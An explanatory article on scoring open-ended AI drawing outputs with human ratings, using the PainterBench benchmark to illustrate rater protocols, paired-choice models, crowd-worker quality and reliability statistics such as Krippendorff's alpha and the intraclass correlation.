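# Grading open-ended AI outputs with human ratings: rater disagreement, item difficulty and benchmark validity

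## Scoring answers that have no answer key

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to compare models. In most benchmarks, every task has a correct answer, and a program checks the model's output against it. Other benchmarks have open-ended tasks. A researcher might give a language model a canvas with a short bent line on it and tell it to make the most original drawing it can using the line. One model might turn the line into a snail's shell, and another into a robot's jaw. No drawing is the correct answer, so the researcher has several people rate each one on a short scale and averages the ratings.

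Few benchmarks rely on human ratings alone. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. About 81% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 13% used human ratings for part of it. Only 1.8%, about eight benchmarks, used human ratings alone.

### Drawing tasks with and without a target

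An answer key gives higher scores to outputs that are closer to the stored answer, which does not work well when the task is to make an original drawing. If a researcher stored the best drawing that a professional illustrator had made from the bent line, the top score would go to a copy of it, which is about the least original response a model could give. Storing a thousand reference drawings would not help, because a really new idea is the one least likely to be among them.

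Many drawing tests do have a target. In *LTD-Bench*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) ask models to draw the letter K in a grid of zeros and ones, five rows by four columns. Ten annotators then judge whether the result is a K. If two of them disagree, either the drawing is a borderline case or one of them has made a mistake. At the hardest level, models must draw subjects such as a cat with pointed ears, long whiskers and round eyes. Here the researchers replaced the human judges with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, because they thought personal taste would affect the scores. GPT-4.1 applies a written scale from 0 to 1. Most of that scale still depends on the target, and a picture that nobody could identify as a cat scores 0. But a drawing that meets every requirement gets 0.8 if it looks poor and 0.9 if it looks excellent, so the top scores still depend on taste, in this case the model's.

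The best-known drawing test for language models has no scores. In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison asked 16 models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a text format that describes shapes. Willison (2024) explained in *Pelicans on a bicycle* that he liked pelicans and was fairly sure the training data contained no such files. He posted the pictures for readers to look at. Anyone can see whether there is a pelican and whether it is on a bicycle, but the test has no rule for deciding how much better one pelican is than another, and it has only one task. Willison (2026) himself calls it "deeply unscientific".

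Looking at the drawings is not enough to answer a comparative question. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) investigated whether AI companies had been training their models on the famous prompt for a pelican riding a bicycle. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times through seven models, producing 1,008 drawings. He used two other AI models to help evaluate them. The seven models drew pelicans no better than other animals, and bicycles no better than other vehicles.

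### Incomplete drawings, from schoolchildren to language models

Psychologists faced the lack of an answer key decades earlier, when they tried to measure creativity in children. E. Paul Torrance published his Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking in 1966. One of the drawing tasks gives the child ten minutes to complete ten unfinished figures. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* (Abdulla Alabbasi, Paek and colleagues, 2022) traces this task to an older Drawing Completion Test by Kate Franck. The task is based on the idea, from Gestalt psychology, that people feel an urge to complete an unfinished figure in the simplest way, and that creative people are better at resisting it.

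Torrance scored originality using a list of common responses to each figure, with credit for drawings that were not on the list. If many children make a flower out of a given squiggle, a flower scores 0. *The Dancers’ Visuospatial Body Map Explains Their Enhanced Divergence*, a study of children that used the Italian edition of the test, gives the cut-offs. An idea scores 0 if at least 5% of a reference group of 500 people (25 or more) produced it, 1 if at least 2% but less than 5% did, and 2 if it was rarer.

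This method needs very little judgement from the scorer, but it measures rarity within a particular group at a particular time, so the test's publishers compile separate norms for different cultures and renew them every ten years. Rarity also depends on sample size. *AuDrA* (Patterson, Barbot and colleagues, 2023) notes that an idea only one person in a small group has may turn out to be fairly common once many more people have taken the test. The TCT-DP, a drawing test from the 1980s, instead gives scorers a checklist, which is a kind of answer key because someone has decided beforehand which features a creative drawing has. *Creativity*, a study of brain connectivity that used the test, lists fourteen categories, including humour, perspective and the crossing of boundaries, for a maximum of 72 points.

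AI researchers have mostly adopted a more recent design, the Multi-Trial Creative Ideation task (MTCI), from Barbot's *The Dynamics of Creative Ideation* (2018). Barbot had two main criticisms of the classic tests. First, people performed very differently on tasks that differed only in the starting stimulus. The number of ideas a person produced for one stimulus typically correlated at only 0.30 to 0.40 with the number for another. Second, because people could give as many responses as time allowed, originality scores largely reflected the number of responses, often correlating with it above 0.80. The MTCI therefore presents many different stimuli, takes exactly one response to each, and sets no time limit. Everyone gives the same number of responses, so their averages are comparable.

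Patterson and colleagues assembled more than 13,000 human drawings and asked people to rate each one from 1 ("not at all creative") to 5 ("very creative"), instead of checking it against a list of common answers. They asked raters to judge the idea, not how artistic or pretty the drawing was.

In *Pencils to Pixels*, Nath, del Cuvillo y Schröder and Stevenson (2025) gave three of Barbot's shapes to DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, and compared the results with drawings by children and adults. Two-thirds of the output ignored the shape or added colour, so they generated 1,350 images to get 450 usable ones. Two expert raters scored the AI drawings lowest, at 0.21 to 0.36 depending on the prompt, against 0.43 for the adults. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) used a related test with twelve abstract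 shapes. Their 255 raters gave visual artists the highest ratings and the image generator, when its prompt contained no human idea, the lowest.

### PainterBench

The running example from here on is *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, September 2026), a benchmark that found the opposite. It tested language models instead of image generators. The model draws on a canvas of 400 by 400 pixels by calling tools that each place one kind of mark, such as lines, circles or dots, always in black and with the same stroke width. After each turn it receives the updated canvas. It can undo and erase, but it cannot remove the starting shape, and it decides when the drawing is finished.

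Of the 30 starting shapes, 20 are open line fragments and 10 are outlines of recognizable objects, such as a pair of scissors. Fourteen models from seven companies drew from each shape five times, producing 2,100 drawings. For comparison, the researchers took 300 human drawings from the collection of Patterson and colleagues, made from similar but not identical shapes. Twelve people recruited online rated each drawing from 1 to 5 on how creative it was and, separately, on whether it showed a recognizable object or scene. The researchers did not tell them that machines had made most of the drawings.

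After an adjustment for differences in how raters used the scale, the researchers expressed the results between 0 and 1:

| | Models (2,100 drawings) | Human sample (300 drawings) |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Recognizability | 0.45 | 0.53 |

On average, the raters found the models' drawings more creative than the human ones but harder to recognize. The models varied widely. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.81 on creativity and also beat the human sample on recognizability, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 0.35 on creativity and fell below the human average on both measures. On the original five-point scale, the 14 models averaged about 3.0 for creativity, a middling rating, and the human sample averaged 2.4, which is fairly low.

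A list of common responses in Torrance's manner would have been a poor substitute for the raters. GPT-6 Astra drew a snail in 36 of its 150 trials. If few people draw snails from those shapes, a list compiled from human drawings would have given full marks to all 36. (Ratings do not entirely escape this problem, since each rater judges one drawing at a time and cannot know how often the model has had the same idea.)

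How much we can conclude from the four averages depends on who the raters were, how far they agreed, which shapes were chosen, how much a model's drawings vary between attempts, and what the raters meant by "creative". We need a few terms to distinguish these factors.

### The layers of the data, and some vocabulary

An *item* is one task given to the model, which in PainterBench is one starting shape. A *response* is one answer to an item, in this case one finished drawing. A *replicate* is a further, independent response by the same model to the same item. A *rating* is one rater's judgement of one response, usually a whole number from 1 to 5. The *composite score* of a response is the average of all its ratings, after any adjustment.

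The data therefore come in layers: models respond to items, each item draws several responses from each model, and each response receives several ratings.

| Layer | In PainterBench | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Language models with drawing tools | 14 |
| Items | Starting shapes, the same for every model | 30 |
| Responses | Drawings, five per model and shape | 2,100 |
| Ratings | Twelve per drawing on each of two questions | 50,400 |

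In symbols, let $y_{mirj}$ be the creativity rating that rater $j$ gives to response $r$ of model $m$ to item $i$, already adjusted. The composite score of that response is the mean over its twelve raters,

$$\bar{y}_{mir} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12} y_{mirj},$$

and the model's overall score is the mean of its 30 × 5 = 150 composites.

Each averaging step discards information. A composite of 3 may come from twelve raters who all chose 3, or from six who chose 1 and six who chose 5. Each layer also has its own source of variation, which more data in another layer cannot remove. With 1,200 raters per drawing instead of 12, the researchers would know very precisely how people like these rate the five drawings a model made from one shape, but they would learn nothing more about what a sixth drawing would look like or how well the model would do on a thirty-first shape.

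A *construct* is the property that a benchmark is meant to measure, such as originality in drawing. Unlike a person's height, which can be measured directly, a construct has to be inferred from indicators (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between responses rather than rating error. If composite scores across a set of drawings have a variance of 0.50, and 0.10 of that comes from which raters happened to see which drawing, the reliability is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The term is broader in educational testing, where *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) also includes consistency across occasions and editions of a test. It is worth checking which kinds of consistency a reported coefficient covers, because a coefficient for consistency across raters does not measure consistency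 across replicates.

*Validity* is how far evidence and argument support reading the scores as measures of the construct. According to "Validity", a chapter of the testing standards published by American educational and psychological associations, it is a mistake to speak of the validity of a test, because one validates an interpretation of its scores for a particular use. For example, the same PainterBench ratings might support the claim that online raters find GPT-6 Astra's drawings more creative than Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's, but not the claim that GPT-6 Astra is more creative than people.

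Scores need some reliability to support any claim, but perfectly reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose someone scored the PainterBench drawings for creativity by counting the black pixels. Two computers would always get the same count, so the measurement error would be zero and the reliability 1. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender found that this count correlates with rated creativity at 0.40 across the models' drawings, but that means ink accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the ratings (0.40 squared). The count would also rank the models badly. Claude Opus 5 would easily rank first, with more than three and a half times the ink of the average human drawing, but the raters placed it eighth of the 14. Among its own drawings, the ones with more ink tended to get lower creativity ratings.

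Nath and colleagues scored their drawings with two automated tools as well as with the two experts. The tools agreed closely with each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), and so did the experts, at 0.82. Between the experts' average and the tools' average, the correlation was only 0.48. The experts rated the AI drawings the least creative and the tools rated them the most creative, so although each pair was consistent, they cannot both have been right about the same construct. Ink density, which nobody would propose as a measure of creativity, carried about three times as much weight in predicting the tools' scores as in predicting the experts'.

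## Ways of collecting ratings

PainterBench's raters scored one drawing at a time, using whole numbers from 1 to 5. They could also have picked the more creative of two drawings, chosen the best and worst of four, or scored each drawing on a list of separate criteria. The format affects how hard the rater's job is and what the numbers mean.

### Scales, choices and rubrics

On a *fixed scale*, the rater judges each response separately, so a researcher can report that one group of drawings averaged 3.0 and another 2.4. But a 3 may mean different things to different people. One rater might keep 5 for a masterpiece, while another gives it to any drawing they enjoy. Precise labels help raters agree. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues had people rate how well images matched their captions. They measured agreement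 with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Alpha was 0.07 with vague labels such as "matches somehow" and 0.26 with labels such as "has a few minor discrepancies". Labels like these are harder to write for creativity, because there is no caption to compare the drawing with.

In a *paired choice*, the rater sees two responses and picks one. Otani and colleagues consider this easier than scoring and say it tends to give more consistent results. It also removes one source of disagreement, since a strict rater and a lenient one can prefer the same response even if they would score it differently.

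In a *best–worst choice*, the rater sees several responses, often four, and picks the best and the worst. If the rater sees drawings A, B, C and D and picks A as the best and D as the worst, that gives the order within five of the six pairs, all except B and C. A drawing can be scored by subtracting the number of times raters chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then dividing by the number of times it appeared. The format gets a lot of information from two clicks, but the rater has to keep four drawings in mind. It seems rare in image evaluation. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on image generation, of which 20 used human raters. Ten of those had raters choose the best of two or more images, nine had them rank several, and three used a scale.

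A *rubric* splits the judgement into separate criteria, which can be features marked present or absent, or matters of taste rated on scales. Rondini and colleagues had each rater score 120 drawings from 1 to 7 on liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and interest, a total of 600 judgements per person. A rubric can show why a drawing did badly, but somebody has to choose the criteria beforehand, and also their weights if the researcher wants a single score.

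In *Human perception and machine vision reveal rich latent structure*, Jensen, Sumanthiran and colleagues (2023) used both a rubric and paired choices to score the same 305 drawings of people, made by children and young adults. For the rubric, two trained raters checked each drawing for 12 features, such as eyes, arms and clothes. For the paired choices, 58 online workers saw random pairs and chose "the better drawing of a person". They made 10,107 judgements, so each drawing appeared about 66 times. A drawing's score was the share of its pairings that it won. The two scores correlated at 0.91.

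This is impressive for untrained workers who each earned a dollar, but the drawings ranged from toddlers' scribbles to university students' work, so almost any sensible method would rank them in roughly the same order. The task also had a standard to judge against, since better drawings of people generally include more human features. Even so, some drawings with the same number of features clearly differed in quality.

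### Turning choices into scores

The share of comparisons won is a fair score if everyone meets similar opponents. If one model mostly meets weak opponents, its share will be too high. The usual remedy is the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, which gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A computer repeatedly adjusts the strengths until each competitor's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Many papers write the same model with $\beta_i = \ln p_i$, which makes the probability a logistic function of the difference $\beta_i - \beta_j$.

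Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, applied the model to four image generators that newer systems have since overtaken. They work for Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback. Each generator made four images for each of 282 prompts, and the researchers paired every image with all the other generators' images for the same prompt. About 26 people voted on each pair for each of three questions, for a total of more than two million votes from 144,292 people. On the question of which image people preferred, Flux.1 came first with a strength of 29.86 and Stable Diffusion last with 21.99. The model's estimate of how often Flux.1 would win is therefore

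$$\frac{29.86}{29.86 + 21.99} \approx 0.58.$$

People would still prefer the last-placed generator's image about 42% of the time. The huge number of votes makes the order of the models fairly certain, but the gap between them is small. More votes also can't correct for faulty images. After the study, the researchers found that an error had spoiled Stable Diffusion's images for 19 of the prompts, though they thought the effect on the results was negligible.

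Paired choices say nothing about the absolute level of quality. If we multiply all four strengths by ten, every probability stays the same, so the same votes could have come from four excellent generators or four terrible ones. If people had compared PainterBench's drawings in pairs, we might know that they usually preferred the models' drawings to the human ones, but not that they found the models' drawings middling. (The adjustment that PainterBench makes for strict raters gives up part of this advantage, because it measures each rating against the same person's other ratings.)

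The results also depend on the opponents. A model with a strength of 2 will win 67% of its comparisons with a model of strength 1, but only 33% with a model of strength 4. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which people play two AI-built games and vote for the better one, reports both the raw share of wins and a Bradley–Terry score that corrects for the opponents' strength. The correction needs votes that connect the competitors, directly or through others, so two separate studies with no models in common cannot be placed on one scale. Otani and colleagues chose fixed scales for this reason, because they expected the models used for comparison to become outdated quickly.

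### How current image arenas collect votes

The best-known source of paired choices is the public website LMArena, now also called Arena. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), users type a prompt, see images from two models, and pick the one they prefer. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the site's image leaderboards are based on millions of votes and cover more than 50 models. Voters write the prompts, so the site has no fixed set of items, unlike PainterBench with its 30 shapes.

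Other arenas have more control over who votes. Alibaba invited more than 200 evaluators from various professions to vote in its AI Arena, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), and later opened it to the public. According to the survey, the site reports a model's score only after the model has taken part in at least 10,000 anonymous comparisons.

Arenas often report their results as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. On that scale, Flux.1's lead over Stable Diffusion would be about 53 points.

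When people compare chatbots on Arena, they can also vote for a tie or for "both bad". Only "both bad" expresses an absolute judgement, and the usual analysis discards that information. *RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena's method, counts "both bad" as half a win for each side, like a tie, while *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves such votes out. In one comparison in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), on a new image generator, the model had 293 wins, 64 losses and 100 ties, for a score of 75.1%. The ties include any "both bad" votes. The score would be the same if all 100 were "both bad", meaning that voters rejected both images more than a fifth of the time, or if none were, in which case voters may have liked nearly all the images.

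Public voting has two other weaknesses. The Arena data analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* do not identify voters, so nobody can tell how many people cast the votes or correct for one person's habits. Voters may also respond to something other than quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* used people's choices between images of faces to simulate a leaderboard 10,000 times. The more attractive face tended to win, largely regardless of where the image came from. Similarly, people prefer longer and more heavily formatted text answers, and Arena's default text ranking has adjusted for such features since May 2025.

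### Consensual assessment

None of these methods determines what standard the rater should apply. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed letting the raters decide. Under her *consensual assessment technique*, a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers, working independently, agree that it is. In a typical study, participants make a paper collage that "makes them feel silly", and about ten artists rate the collages for creativity without a definition of the word.

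Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) argue in *Consensual Assessment* that it may be impossible to state objective criteria for creativity, and that supposedly objective tests often rely on the test maker's own intuition about what is creative. Training the judges does not solve the problem. If a researcher teaches ten people to give high marks to unusual perspectives and they then agree, this mainly shows that the teaching worked. Ten people who agree without any teaching or discussion have probably noticed something in the collages.

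The technique has five requirements:

- Judges must know the kind of work they are judging. For collages this includes most people, but for computer programs it does not.
- They must work independently, without training or specific criteria.
- They must rate the products relative to one another. Compared with the greatest collages ever made, nearly all the participants' work would end up at the bottom of the scale.
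- Each judge must see the products in a different random order. If everyone saw the same order and became harsher towards the end, their shared drift would look like agreement.
- When the task is new, judges should also rate technical quality and, if appropriate, aesthetic appeal. Otherwise they may simply be calling a collage creative because they like it.

Researchers do not always follow these rules. In *A Scattered CAT*, a critical review, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) found one study in which two judges rated 439 engineering designs and another in which 134 people rated two mobile phones. Some researchers had trained their judges or let them discuss the work first. Even Hennessey and colleagues accept a form of training for non-experts. They describe a study in which non-experts first looked at 16 drawings and the experts' ratings of those drawings. The non-experts' ratings of a new set of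 drawings then correlated with the experts' at 0.91. Such training is useful for someone who needs a cheap substitute for experts, but the non-experts' agreement is no longer independent evidence, because they have learned the experts' standard.

### The AuDrA protocol

PainterBench takes its human drawings and rating question from AuDrA, the project in which Patterson and colleagues collected ratings to train an automated scorer. AuDrA's main set has 11,075 drawings made from 14 starting shapes. Fifty undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University, with an average age of 19, rated the drawings for course credit. The researchers trained the raters first, which departs from Amabile's rules, but did not ask them to count particular features.

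Each student rated a planned subset of the drawings. Every drawing was labeled with what it showed, based on the artist's own description. The instructions explained that adults and children from different countries had made the drawings. The researchers combined each drawing's ratings after adjusting for differences in how the students used the scale.

Some later papers overstate how many people rated each drawing. *Lines Are Ideas* (2026) says that 50 trained annotators scored each one, and *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) gives about 50 raters per drawing, although it also mentions that the design left ratings out on purpose. The whole pool had 50 raters, and when Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender went back to the individual ratings, they found a median of 8 per drawing. This matters to anyone who treats the scores as a nearly exact record of human opinion, because the random error in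 an average of 8 ratings is about two and a half times as large as in an average of 50.

### Leaving ratings out on purpose

If all 50 students had rated every drawing, they would have given more than 550,000 ratings, which would have taken each student 22 hours at 500 ratings an hour. A *planned missing design* reduces this work by having each rater judge only some of the responses, chosen so that the missing ratings do not favour any response.

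Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty, in *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*, explain how to build a design in which each rater scores only some of the responses. Suppose there are three raters and each response needs two ratings. The researcher assigns a third of the responses to each possible pair of raters (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3). Each rater then scores two-thirds of the responses and shares some of them with each of the other raters. The researcher can use this overlap to tell whether a rater who gives low marks is strict or just received worse responses. The researcher can then adjust the design by adding or removing a rating for a random share of the responses.

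To find out how many ratings they need, researchers can simulate the study before paying anyone. Forthmann and colleagues started with real ratings by three students of 3,236 ideas for unusual uses of a box or a rope. From these they estimated how much raters differ in strictness and in how well they tell good ideas from bad ones. They then had a computer invent 1,000 responses whose true quality was known, generate ratings from imaginary raters with similar habits, and estimate the quality from those ratings alone. They repeated this 500 times for each of 74 designs and checked how closely the estimates matched the truth. Two of the designs with four raters, at $10 an hour, compare as follows:

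| Design | Correlation with true quality | Rating time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four rate every response | 0.83 | 8.0 hours | $80 |
| Three ratings each, plus a fourth for 20% of responses | 0.80 | 6.2 hours | $62 |

The cheaper design saves 22% and still reaches the researchers' target correlation of 0.80. But these correlations are averages over 500 simulated studies, and individual studies varied with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a single study with the cheaper design could easily get 0.70 or 0.90. The simulation also bases its differences between raters on only three people, one of whom was far stricter and more discerning than the other two. Forthmann and colleagues advise repeating all the steps for other raters and tasks.

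### The PainterBench protocol

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender recruited workers through CloudResearch, a crowdsourcing platform. They required each worker to have completed at least 100 earlier tasks, with an acceptance rate of 95%, and kept the pool balanced by gender. After a pilot study, they chose 12 raters per drawing.

Each worker read a short instruction and rated a single batch of 30 drawings for creativity and recognizability. The study covered 3,000 drawings: 2,100 from the main experiment, 600 from side experiments and 300 by humans. Each drawing received 12 ratings on each of the two questions, for a total of 72,000 ratings in 1,200 batches. The researchers report 1,254 workers, and the pilot probably accounts for some of the extra workers. Workers earned $13.50 an hour and the median batch took 3 minutes 21 seconds, so a batch cost about 75 cents and the entire dataset about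 $900, before any platform fees. The researchers excluded three workers who gave every drawing the same rating.

The instruction told workers that there were no right or wrong answers, which fits consensual assessment. It also told them to rate each drawing "on its own", which is the opposite of Amabile's third requirement, although workers may well have compared the drawings after seeing a few. Thirty drawings per worker is a small sample for learning each worker's rating habits. If the batches were fixed, workers with different batches had no drawings in common, so the ratings lacked the overlap that Forthmann and colleagues rely on.

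PainterBench's workers also had less information than AuDrA's students. They did not see titles, which could have helped when they could not tell what a drawing showed. They read only that "the artist" had completed a shape, with no mention of children. Such details can affect ratings. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment in which undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. Those who were given the artists' ages, even false ones, gave higher creativity ratings than those who were not. It is therefore safer to compare PainterBench's models with the 300 human drawings that the same pool of workers rated than with AuDrA's original scores.

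### Careless, tired and automated raters

Crowd workers have an incentive to finish quickly. PainterBench had to exclude workers who gave the same rating throughout, because its adjustment divides by the spread of each worker's ratings, which is zero for them. This check misses workers who click at random. Random clicking does not favour any model, but it shrinks the expected differences between models' ratings, by about a sixth if two of a drawing's twelve raters always click at random.

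A good record on the platform is a weak safeguard against poor ratings. Otani and colleagues tested several ways of filtering workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing site, using 100 real photographs and 100 images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. Workers in one group had each completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%, a much stricter standard than PainterBench's. They typically spent 12 seconds on each image, and their ratings of how real the images looked had an alpha of only 0.11. Workers to whom Amazon had given "Master" status for good work typically spent 25 seconds and reached an alpha of 0.53. On average, the first group gave the AI images 3.81 out of 5 for realism and the photographs 4.78, while the Masters gave them 2.65 and 4.58 respectively. The gap between photographs and AI images was therefore about half as large with the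 first group.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen checked their voters during the task by mixing in comparisons with an obvious answer. They also made anyone who answered faster than a set minimum wait five seconds. Obvious comparisons are harder to design for creativity, where few answers are clearly wrong, although rating a blank canvas as very creative would be suspicious. PainterBench's paper describes no attention checks. PainterBench's workers spent about 7 seconds on each drawing, including both questions, which is quick, but people can take in a simple line drawing at a glance.

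Fatigue is a bigger problem for small pools of raters. If 8 was also the average number of ratings per drawing in AuDrA, each student rated nearly 1,800 drawings. Patterson and colleagues themselves warn that fatigue makes ratings less reliable and less valid. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, workers could stop at any time, and only 25 of the 58 finished all 200 pairs. PainterBench's batches were short, so fatigue was probably minor.

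A newer worry is that workers will show the drawings to an AI model and copy its answers. This is now easy to do, since *How LLMs See Creativity* tests models that rate drawings without any training examples. It would also be hard to detect, because an AI model would vary its ratings and recognize a blank canvas. It might also agree with the average human rating better than most individual people do, in which case a filter that removes unusual raters would keep its ratings. If many workers did this, agreement could rise while the scores came to reflect an AI model's ratings instead of people's, a serious flaw in a benchmark that compares the two. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender report no check for it. Their workers' speed is mildly reassuring, because most people would need more than three and a half minutes to upload 30 drawings by hand, but a browser tool that reads the page and fills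 in the answers could easily work that fast.

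## Agreement, reliability and the number of ratings needed

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender report a low Krippendorff's alpha (0.25) and a high intraclass correlation (0.80) for the same PainterBench ratings of the creativity of drawings. The alpha measures how well individual workers' ratings agree, while the intraclass correlation measures how reliable the average of twelve workers' ratings is. An average can be reliable even if individuals often disagree, because their errors partly cancel out.

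### Percent agreement and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose four raters, A to D, rate five drawings from 1 to 5.

| Drawing | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

All four raters put drawing 5 first or joint first, and A, B and C never put two drawings in opposite orders. But C scores every drawing one or two points higher than B does.

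*Percent agreement* is usually the share of pairs of raters who gave a response the same rating. Each drawing has six pairs of raters, which makes 30 pairs, and only 5 of them (17%) match. We would expect 20% if everyone picked numbers at random. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating the policies of scientific journals, uses a stricter version that counts only the cases in which all the raters agree. Agreement here is zero by that measure.

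Percent agreement treats near misses the same as complete disagreement. If we also accept ratings that are one point apart, agreement rises from 17% to 73%. Percent agreement can also make raters look more reliable than they are. If two raters each give a 3 to 90% of drawings and a 4 to the rest, choosing at random without looking at the drawings, they will agree 82% of the time.

*Krippendorff's alpha* deals with both problems. It compares the disagreement about the same drawing with the disagreement we would see if the ratings had nothing to do with the drawings:

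$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same drawing, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the table. If disagreement is the squared difference, $D_o$ is 1.80 and $D_e$ is 3.07, so alpha is 0.41. PainterBench uses an ordinal version, which replaces each rating with its position in the ranking of all the ratings, so that the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. With this version, alpha is 0.43 in this example.

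Alpha counts every difference between ratings of the same drawing as error, including differences in *severity*, which is how low or high a rater consistently rates compared with others. C's generosity therefore lowers alpha even though C and B agree about which drawings are better.

### The intraclass correlation

An *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the variance of interest divided by the total variance, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation*. The several versions of the ICC differ in which variances they include in the total.

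To calculate them, we assume that each rating is the sum of the overall mean, an effect of the drawing, an effect of the rater, and a residual. For example, D gave drawing 2 a rating of 1. The drawing's mean is 2.5, and D's ratings average 0.4 below the overall mean, so we would have expected about 2.1, and the residual is −1.1. It might reflect D's taste, a lapse of attention, or anything else specific to this rater and this drawing.

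The standard method, analysis of variance, summarizes the table with three *mean squares*:

| Source | How to calculate it | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Between drawings | Variance of the five drawing means, times 4 raters | 3.93 |
| Between raters | Variance of the four rater means, times 5 drawings | 3.07 |
| Residual | Sum of the squared residuals (4.3), divided by 12 | 0.36 |

(The 12 is the number of drawings minus one, times the number of raters minus one.) The mean square between drawings contains some residual noise, because each drawing's mean does. Subtracting that noise gives the variance of each part:

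$$\sigma^2_{\text{drawing}} = \frac{3.93-0.36}{4} = 0.89, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} = \frac{3.07-0.36}{5} = 0.54, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{residual}} = 0.36.$$

Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025) define two coefficients from these variances in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*. The ICC for *consistency* leaves the rater variance out, and the ICC for *absolute agreement* includes it:

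$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{0.89}{0.89+0.36} = 0.71, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{0.89}{0.89+0.54+0.36} = 0.50.$$

The 0.50 is lower than the 0.71 only because its denominator includes the variance in rater severity, 0.54. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both coefficients. If they are nearly equal, the raters use the scale in much the same way, and if consistency is clearly higher, some raters are stricter than others.

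Whether raters need consistency or absolute agreement depends on how the ratings will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that consistency is enough for picking out the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but picking out faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. For drawings, a statement such as "this model averages 3.0, a middling rating" also requires absolute agreement. Absolute agreement also matters if different drawings have different raters, since one drawing may then score higher just because its raters were more generous.

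In that case, we often cannot separate severity from the residual. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* describes the *one-way ICC*, which suits studies where a different set of raters judges each response. It counts all differences between raters of the same response as error. For our five drawings it is 0.46, and with many drawings it would almost equal alpha calculated from squared differences.

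| Coefficient | Value here | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 17% | Any difference, however small |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 | Severity and residual |
| One-way ICC | 0.46 | Severity and residual, not separated |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.50 | Severity and residual, estimated separately |
| ICC for consistency | 0.71 | Residual only |

All of these describe single raters. For the average of the four raters, consistency is 0.91. Psychologists often report this figure as *Cronbach's alpha*, which is easy to confuse with Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's alpha for this table is 0.41, so a reported "alpha" is hard to interpret unless the paper says which one it is.

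### From one rater to many

The step from 0.71 to 0.91 follows from a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Let $\sigma^2_s$ be the variance of real differences between drawings and $\sigma^2_e$ the error variance of one rating. The reliability of a single rating is

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_e}.$$

If we average $k$ ratings of each drawing, the real differences stay the same. If the raters' errors are independent, the error variance falls to $\sigma^2_e/k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

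$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_e/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}.$$

(The second form comes from multiplying the top and bottom by $k$ and dividing both by $\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_e$.) With four raters and a single-rater consistency of 0.71, the formula gives 2.84/3.13 = 0.91. With the absolute agreement of 0.50 instead, it gives 0.80.

The assumption of independent errors matters because averaging will not remove a preference that all the raters share. If they are all impressed by dense shading, the formula will count that preference as a real difference between drawings.

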